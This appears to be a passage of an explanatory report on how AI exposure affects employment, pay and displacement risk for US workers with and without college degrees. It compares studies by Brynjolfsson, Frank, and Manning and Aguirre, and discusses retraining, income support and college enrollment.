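The share of graduates in jobs that don't need a degree, which would include a graduate working in a shop or restaurant, has not changed much. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, citing data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that this share has edged up over the past three years but is still lower than in 2017. The institute concludes that graduates' greater exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak labor market. These findings are consistent with the Census study only if the shift into shops and restaurants is limited to a minority of majors, as the study's results suggest.

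### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual dating of the decline in exposed occupations from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It extends the records of unemployment claims to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations, such as computing, normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than workers in unexposed ones, such as construction. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office workers could work from home. It began to narrow sharply in early 2022, months before the launch, and risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off after the launch instead of rising faster.

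The team found a similar pattern in more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely to enter the most exposed tenth of jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had been at the same stage, and this gap appeared before the launch. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so their difficulties were not specific to AI-exposed work. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their peers, but this reversal disappeared when the team followed every class for the same length of time.

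Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged before ChatGPT. In their data, exposed young workers gained about 13 percentage points on unexposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and had lost that gain by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below their starting level relative to the unexposed group. A correction of pandemic hiring explains the return to the old level but not the further fall, which would need another cause.

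Claims for unemployment benefits are also a poor way to detect a decline in hiring. New graduates who have never held a job usually can't claim, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge. If employers stop recruiting but keep their staff, young people's employment in exposed jobs falls and the number of claims hardly changes. Both data sets could therefore be accurate for the period since 2022.

A few states, including California and Washington, are exceptions to the national pattern. Unemployment risk for computer workers increased there after the launch, and Frank and colleagues do not rule out AI as a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a separate California study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with a college education.

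ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is a rough dividing line, because models were already improving and have improved much faster since, and employers can change their hiring plans based on what they expect AI to do. A decline that began before the launch is strong evidence that something besides chatbots contributed to it in 2022. It is weaker evidence about the causes in 2025 or 2026, when the tools were far more capable.

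### Interest rates, the technology slump and remote work

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and the two research teams reach opposite conclusions about how much this mattered. When Frank and colleagues allowed the effect of exposure on unemployment risk to vary with the interest rate, exposure had no significant additional effect after ChatGPT's launch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used an existing estimate of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their result barely changed, from −17.9 points to −17.8.

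Both tests have weaknesses. Interest rates were low for most of the years before ChatGPT and high for most of the time since, so a model that freely estimates how exposed jobs respond to rates can attribute an effect of AI to rates. The sensitivity estimates come from data before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not capture how higher rates affected software companies and consultancies. The later payroll data are some evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had begun to fall.

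Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. From 2022, US tax law also required them to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years, which made programmers more expensive to employ. These changes explain little of the payroll result. The gap for the most exposed young workers is 19.3 points overall, 19.0 without computer occupations, and 16.6 without technology firms. The slump in technology hiring could matter more in the Census study, where a few technical majors may make up much of the most exposed group.

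Remote work is harder to rule out. It may discourage employers from hiring beginners, who learn from colleagues nearby, and jobs that people can do at home tend to be exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same model on the ADP data, only the link with AI remained. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

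A general hiring freeze would produce a similar pattern even without AI. Graduates start their careers at 22 or later, so a freeze first shrinks the youngest age group in graduate jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this explanation is weaker.

The choice of exposure score seems to explain little of the dispute, since both teams tried several scores and neither changed its conclusion. The level of occupational detail probably matters more. The unemployment records have 22 occupation groups, while the payroll estimates use more than 600 occupations, enough to separate receptionists from other office workers.

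### Pay

Pay has changed less than employment, at least for people who keep or find exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates across ages and levels of exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Among young people starting a new job, real base pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs, so the data could miss a cut in total pay.

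This is consistent with the 13 percent drop in earnings in the Census study, which follows people into whatever job they take. Suppose 100 graduates of a major would each have earned $60,000, but 20 of them now work in shops for $30,000. Average earnings fall 10 percent, to $54,000, even though no employer has cut anyone's pay.

Frank and colleagues estimated starting salaries from the LinkedIn profiles. Graduates in more exposed jobs earned more than their peers before ChatGPT's launch, and this premium was about 70 percent smaller afterward. Graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills lost slightly less of the premium, so the results give students little reason to avoid writing or programming courses. But the salaries are a commercial model's predictions based on job title, employer and similar details, and students choose their own courses, so the courses themselves may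 not explain the difference. Frank and colleagues also cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone uses chatbots.

None of these studies separately estimates how exposure has changed pay for people with and without degrees. The Census study covers only people with a bachelor's degree, and the payroll study does not break pay down by education. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns included workers at every level of schooling, but their single year of data cannot show a change. To measure AI's effect on the education gradient in pay, a study would need to follow exposed and unexposed workers with the same schooling from before 2022, including those who left exposed jobs.

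## Which workers bear the automation risk

A worker in a highly exposed job may lose little if the employer never adopts AI, or adopts it and keeps its staff. Even a layoff costs less when the worker has savings and can soon find a similar job. A rough way to combine exposure with these other factors is to multiply them:

L = E × A × D × C

L is the worker's expected loss over some period, such as ten years. The other letters stand for:

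- Exposure (E), the share of the job's tasks that AI could do.
- Adoption (A), the chance that the employer uses AI for those tasks.
- Displacement (D), the chance that a worker whose tasks were all exposed would lose the job once the employer adopted AI.
- Cost (C), the loss after displacement, in years of the worker's current pay.

In a hypothetical example, an office clerk without a degree earns $45,000 a year and a graduate analyst earns $90,000.

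| | Office clerk | Graduate analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Adoption (A) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Displacement (D) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Chance of losing the job (E × A × D) | 10% | 6% |
| Cost (C), in years of pay | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss, in years of pay | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Expected loss, in dollars | $9,000 | $5,400 |

The analyst is more exposed and more likely to work for a company that adopts AI, but has a smaller expected loss than the clerk, both in dollars and relative to pay. That ranking depends on the last two factors. If displacement cost the analyst two years' pay instead of one, the expected loss would be $10,800, which is more than the clerk's in dollars but still less relative to pay.

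The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the chance of displacement rises in proportion to exposure. In Autor and Thompson's expertise model, by contrast, pay drops suddenly when machines take over the last expert task. The formula also leaves out workers who keep their jobs at lower pay and young people whom employers never hire.

### Who uses AI at work

College graduates use AI at work more than other workers do. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of US workers, found that 80 percent of college graduates used it at least occasionally, while half of workers without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never did. Fifty-four percent of white-collar workers used it at least monthly, compared with 21 percent of blue-collar workers.

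Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Time at Work* that 45 percent of US workers used AI for their jobs at least once a month. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Time savings rose steeply with education and income.

Exposure to AI only partly predicts its use. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's predicted exposure and its workers' use of AI, so exposure accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers do. Two people with the same job title and degree may therefore differ a good deal in how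 much AI has changed their work.

These surveys suggest that graduates are more likely to use AI, but they measure only workers' own use. A receptionist whose employer installs an automated phone system could lose the job without ever using AI. High use among graduates is therefore better evidence of which workers AI helps than of which workers employers are replacing.

### Job loss and lost earnings by education

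Before AI spread, workers without degrees lost their jobs more often than those with degrees. In *Job Displacement in the United States by Race, Education, and Parental Income*, Shiro and Butcher (2022) used a long-running household survey to follow people aged 25 to 55 who had worked full time for the same employer for at least two years. Between 1989 and 2019, those without a bachelor's degree were 67 percent more likely than those with one to lose that job in a layoff, firing or closure.

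About 2 percent of US workers are displaced in a given year, according to Brookings' *Job displacements hurt workers across the board*. If 40 percent of workers have a degree, the annual risk is about 1.4 percent for graduates and 2.4 percent for everyone else. Over ten years at those rates, about 13 percent of graduates and 21 percent of other workers would lose a job at least once. These figures cover every cause of job loss, including recessions and competition from imports, so they are only a baseline for judging AI's effect. That effect may follow a different pattern, since employers have so far responded to AI more by hiring fewer people than by dismissing current workers.

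Shiro and Butcher estimate that job displacement cut workers' earnings by 57 percent in the following year and by 25 percent in the tenth year. The longer-term loss came mostly from lower pay in the next job, not from fewer hours.

Evidence on which education group loses more is contradictory. In a later summary of the same research, the Chicago Fed's *The High and Lasting Costs of Job Displacement* (2024), graduates lost slightly less than others at first. But by the tenth year they earned 36 percent less than graduates who had kept their jobs, while the gap for workers without a degree was 18 percent. Multiplying each group's chance of displacement by its loss in the tenth year gives

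(1.67 × 18) / (1 × 36) = 0.84

By these figures, workers without a degree had a slightly smaller expected loss that year, relative to their pay, even though they lost jobs much more often. This result depends on the accuracy of the 18 and 36 percent estimates. In their original report, Shiro and Butcher describe the losses as similar across all groups, which suggests the difference is uncertain.

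Goldman Sachs economists studied more than 20,000 Americans, identifying the occupations that had lost the most jobs to technology in each decade since 1980 and following people displaced from them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over ten years than those of people who had never been displaced. Cumulative losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers, who switched occupations more readily and often moved into more analytical work.

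The two studies may differ because they cover different kinds of job loss. Graduates whose employer closes can no longer use knowledge that was valuable mainly to that employer, such as how its systems work and whom to ask, while those in a shrinking occupation may have more reason to change fields early. Manning and Aguirre cite other studies that also disagree. In one, displacement cut wages by 20 percent for people with a bachelor's degree and 3 percent for high school dropouts. In another, from Sweden, more educated workers had smaller losses.

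Schooling may also be a poor predictor of how much any one person loses. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, found that losses varied widely among workers of the same education, age and gender displaced by the same firm. Workers who lost little had quickly changed industry, occupation or region, while those who lost the most made about as many changes, but later.

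### Manning and Aguirre's index of capacity to adapt

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure directly how well workers could cope with losing a job. Their index covers 356 occupations with 95.9 percent of the US workforce, and combines four characteristics:

- Savings, measured by the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
- Transferable skills, meaning how closely the occupation's skills and activities in O*NET match those of other occupations.
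- Local job options, measured by how densely workers are concentrated in the areas where people in the occupation live.
- Age, measured by the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The skills measure gives more weight to occupations that are large or growing, since they offer more openings. For occupation i, it is

Tᵢ = Σ nⱼsᵢⱼ(1 + gⱼ) / Σ nⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

where nⱼ is employment in another occupation j, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two occupations' skills, and gⱼ is the government's projection of job growth in j from 2024 to 2034. Manning and Aguirre put all four characteristics on a common scale, average them with equal weights and convert the result to a percentile. An occupation at 0.75 has a higher capacity to adapt than the occupations of 75 percent of workers.

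Exposure, measured by Eloundou and colleagues' β, had a correlation of 0.502 with the index of capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, were in the lowest quarter for capacity. The remaining 4.5 million were between the lowest quarter and the median.

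The overall correlation between exposure and capacity comes mainly from savings and location. Exposure correlated with savings at 0.59 and with local job density at 0.43, but with transferable skills at only 0.23. Exposed occupations also had slightly more workers over 55, which reduces their capacity. Unlike the IMF's complementarity index, this index does not count required education, so its high scores for graduate jobs do not result from including education in the measure.

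The table compares some highly exposed occupations.

| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity percentile | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
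| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |

Office clerks and financial analysts are equally exposed, but their capacity to adapt is near opposite ends of the scale. The first three occupations in the table employ 5.0 million people, more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million workers. The rest include insurance sales agents, court clerks and payroll clerks. About 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). These workers make up the largest shares of employment in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many administrative staff.

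The figure of 6.1 million depends on the cut-off. Receptionists, at the 30th percentile, narrowly miss the lowest quarter. Including them and three other highly exposed occupations at about the same level would raise the total to 7.4 million.

More seriously, the skills measure does not account for how exposed the alternative jobs are. A secretary's skills transfer most easily to other office jobs, which AI may be shrinking at the same time. The research behind the index mostly concerns isolated closures and layoffs, after which similar jobs still existed elsewhere. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this limit, which also applies to analysts and web developers. These workers' savings would still help them, but their transferable skills might be worth much less.

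Recent government data do not yet show that displaced office workers have more trouble finding work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. By January 2026, 69.2 percent of those from sales and office jobs were working again, compared with 65.3 percent of those from management and professional jobs, a difference that could be due to chance. But these groups are broad, and people who took worse jobs count as reemployed. Among displaced full-time workers who had found full-time work again, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

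Age made a much clearer difference. Of displaced workers aged 25 to 54, 72.9 percent had found work, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. An older analyst with a degree could therefore have more trouble finding work than a younger clerk.

### Why clerical workers score high on both kinds of measure

Clerical work ranks high on the older exposure scores because it consists largely of standard documents with stored records of past cases, and high on the newer ones because it consists largely of reading and writing at a desk. When the technology changed, many graduate jobs rose in the ranking and manual jobs fell, but clerks stayed near the top. The education gradient can therefore change from negative to positive even if exposure does not fall for clerks, who are one of the largest groups of workers without degrees.

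In Manning and Aguirre's data, administrative support has the highest average exposure of any major occupation group, at 0.525, and employs 17.8 million people. Its capacity score is 0.360. Professional and managerial jobs have a lower average exposure, 0.400, and a higher capacity score, 0.734. Their average exposure can be this low because the group includes nurses and others who do much of their work in person.

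Women hold most clerical jobs, so they are overrepresented among highly exposed workers on both kinds of score, including in the Canadian data on suitability for machine learning. When computers took over simpler tasks, secretaries and accounting clerks moved on to harder ones, but language models can now help with many of those too.

### Clerks and plumbers, programmers and nurses

An average for each education group can make very different risks look alike. Suppose workers without degrees are half clerks and half plumbers, and graduates are half programmers and half nurses. The expected losses below are invented and given in years of pay.

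| Education | More exposed job | Less exposed job | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | Clerk, 0.20 | Plumber, 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Degree | Programmer, 0.15 | Nurse, 0.03 | 0.09 |

The two averages differ by only 0.02, but the clerk's expected loss is 0.18 higher than the plumber's, and the programmer's is 0.12 higher than the nurse's. Occupation is therefore a much better predictor of a person's risk here than whether they have a degree.

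Real exposure scores show similar contrasts: the skilled trades score far below most clerical jobs. Manning and Aguirre list electricians, firefighters and health technicians among the occupations with low exposure and high capacity to adapt. They found that computer programmers, despite their savings, have only moderate capacity to adapt compared with other highly exposed workers.

Even occupation averages hide differences between workers. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old computer network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both have the same exposure and capacity scores, but the second would probably have a much harder time after a layoff.

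Workers in jobs with low exposure can also lose income. If many displaced clerks became child care workers, for instance, the extra supply of workers could hold down pay in a job with little direct exposure to AI, as it did for cleaners and waiters when computers spread. The product formula would give the original child care workers almost no expected loss, because their own exposure is close to zero.

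### Three scenarios for the demand for expertise

All the factors in the formula could change as AI improves. In 2025 the National Academies described three scenarios for the demand for expertise that could unfold by 2040. The table summarizes them and what they would probably mean for each education group.

| Scenario | What happens to expertise | Workers without degrees | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
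| Further polarization | AI takes over more middle-skill work, and top experts become more valuable | More clerks and production workers lose their jobs and compete for low-paid service work | Leading professionals gain, while many others lose routine parts of their work |
| Elimination of expertise | Machines outperform people at almost everything | Pay collapses, perhaps later in manual jobs | Pay collapses, and a degree gives little protection |
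| Reinstatement of mass expertise | AI helps trained workers do tasks now reserved for elite professionals | Those with relevant training can enter better jobs | Some do more advanced work, while elite professionals face more competition |

In the polarization scenario, AI writes the first draft of a legal brief or an engineering design and a leading expert finishes it. This would continue the pattern of earlier computerization but reach further into graduate-level work. The committee doubts that experts would always be needed for the final draft. If AI can produce an ordinary brief without supervision, a client may want a lawyer only when the stakes are high or the law is unclear.

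The elimination scenario would make the education gradient almost irrelevant to the distribution of income. Wages and benefits made up about 60 percent of US national income in 2019. If people could no longer earn a living by working, they would depend on what they owned or what governments gave them. The committee did not expect this soon because manual work in unpredictable places was still hard to automate, aging populations were making workers scarce, and earlier technologies had led to new kinds of work. It made this assessment when GPT-4 was the leading model, and AI has since advanced much further in intellectual work than in manual work. If that continues, graduates could lose their advantage first.

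The third scenario is the most hopeful for workers without elite training. The committee's example is nurse practitioners, registered nurses whose extra training lets them diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors could once do. Their number rose from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, and their median salary was $123,000 in 2021. AI could help more workers make a similar move by supplying technical knowledge and guiding them through unfamiliar procedures. They would still need the judgment to notice when something was going wrong, which the committee expects them to gain through supervised practice.

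Nurse practitioners have a master's degree, so the example offers limited encouragement to people without degrees. It shows that work can move from one highly educated group to another. Electricians or medical technicians who took on more advanced work with AI would be closer to the scenario's promise. Good tools don't guarantee that result, either. The committee describes an experiment in which AI predictions were more accurate than those of almost two-thirds of the participating radiologists, but giving radiologists the predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average.

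### Retraining

Some people argue that governments should act before it is certain which workers will lose. In its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), SCSP, a US policy organization, calls for building training pipelines now and expects that AI can mostly augment workers if institutions make the right choices. Boskov recommends targeted retraining in Canada, including for women in highly exposed jobs.

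The education gradient can't show what to train people for. A negative gradient on the 2018 scores might suggest moving clerks into graduate office jobs, many of which now rank high on language-model scores, while a positive one might suggest the trades, which robots could later affect. Training planners would also need to know which employers are hiring and what the jobs pay.

Evidence that retraining works is modest. In the Goldman Sachs study, displaced workers who joined a vocational or technical program within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade, a fifth of the nearly 10-point overall shortfall. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. People who enroll may be more motivated or have more savings than those who don't, so training may not have caused the whole difference.

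Better training programs cost more. The National Academies report that successful ones usually screen applicants, teach skills for a specific occupation and support people who cannot work while they study. Denmark spends 3.1 percent of its national output on labor market programs, including benefits, compared with 0.3 percent in the United States. A country could train many more people at the Danish level of spending, but taxpayers would have to pay for it before knowing how many jobs AI will eliminate.

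Manning and colleagues suggest considering workers' capacity to adapt as well as their exposure, so that money goes to those who need it most. This would give secretaries priority over marketing managers, which exposure alone would not do. But targeting by occupational average would exclude a marketing manager with no savings and include a secretary with plenty. Offering help to anyone who has lost a job avoids that problem, though the help comes too late to prevent the loss.

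### Income support

The best case for income support is that displacement is very costly to workers at every level of education. The Chicago Fed argues that ordinary unemployment insurance is designed for people who will soon return to a similar job, and suggests considering wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between old and new pay. If a clerk's pay fell from $45,000 to $33,000 and the insurance covered half the difference, the clerk would receive $6,000 a year. Equitable Growth (2021) proposes longer unemployment benefits and more use of short-time compensation, which supports workers whose employers cut their hours instead of dismissing them.

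The evidence that such support leads to better jobs is weak. Manning and Aguirre cite an Austrian study in which nine more weeks of unemployment benefits raised pay in the next job by 0.5 percent, and a German one that found a negative effect. But benefits also help people pay their bills, whether or not their next job pays more. Short-time compensation suits a temporary slump better than a permanent loss of tasks to software. None of these policies does much for graduates who never get a first job, even though reduced hiring is the effect of AI with the most evidence so far.

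The education gradient in exposure, whether positive or negative, does not justify restricting support to one education group. Limiting support to workers without degrees would leave out graduates with lasting losses, while focusing it on graduates because of their exposure would miss most of the clerks who have little capacity to adapt.

### College enrollment

Graduates' high exposure has added to doubts about college. The Wall Street Journal's *The New College Unemployment Line* (2025), a skeptical editorial, notes that in 2024 unemployment among people in their twenties was 15.3 percent for new bachelor's graduates and 2.1 percent for new associate's graduates. It also quotes Cleveland Fed researchers, who warn that support for expanding access to college could weaken if graduates keep losing their advantage in finding work. Citing the same research, the human resources association SHRM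 reports that young college graduates now find jobs at about the same rate as high school graduates.

Graduates who have jobs still have better pay and more stable employment, according to SHRM. In *Education Pays 2026*, the College Board reports that full-time workers with only a bachelor's degree earned $31,200 (62 percent) more than high school graduates in 2024. It estimates that a typical graduate recovers the cost of college by age 34. The Chicago Fed found larger long-term losses among displaced graduates but still considers encouraging higher education sound policy.

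These figures describe different stages of a career. Unemployment just after graduation partly reflects the time it takes to find a first job, and many people who earn an associate's degree may already be working. The pay premium is measured mostly among people who graduated before language models existed, and some of them would have earned more than average even without a degree.

College can still pay off even if exposure to AI rises with education. Suppose AI cut college graduates' pay by 10 percent and left high school graduates' pay unchanged. The college premium would fall from $31,200 to about $23,000, or 46 percent of high school graduates' pay, and graduates would take longer to recover the cost of college. Whether college was still worthwhile would depend on the price, the chance of finishing and the field of study. For an 18-year-old, choosing between nursing and programming may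 affect exposure more than choosing between college and an electrician's apprenticeship.
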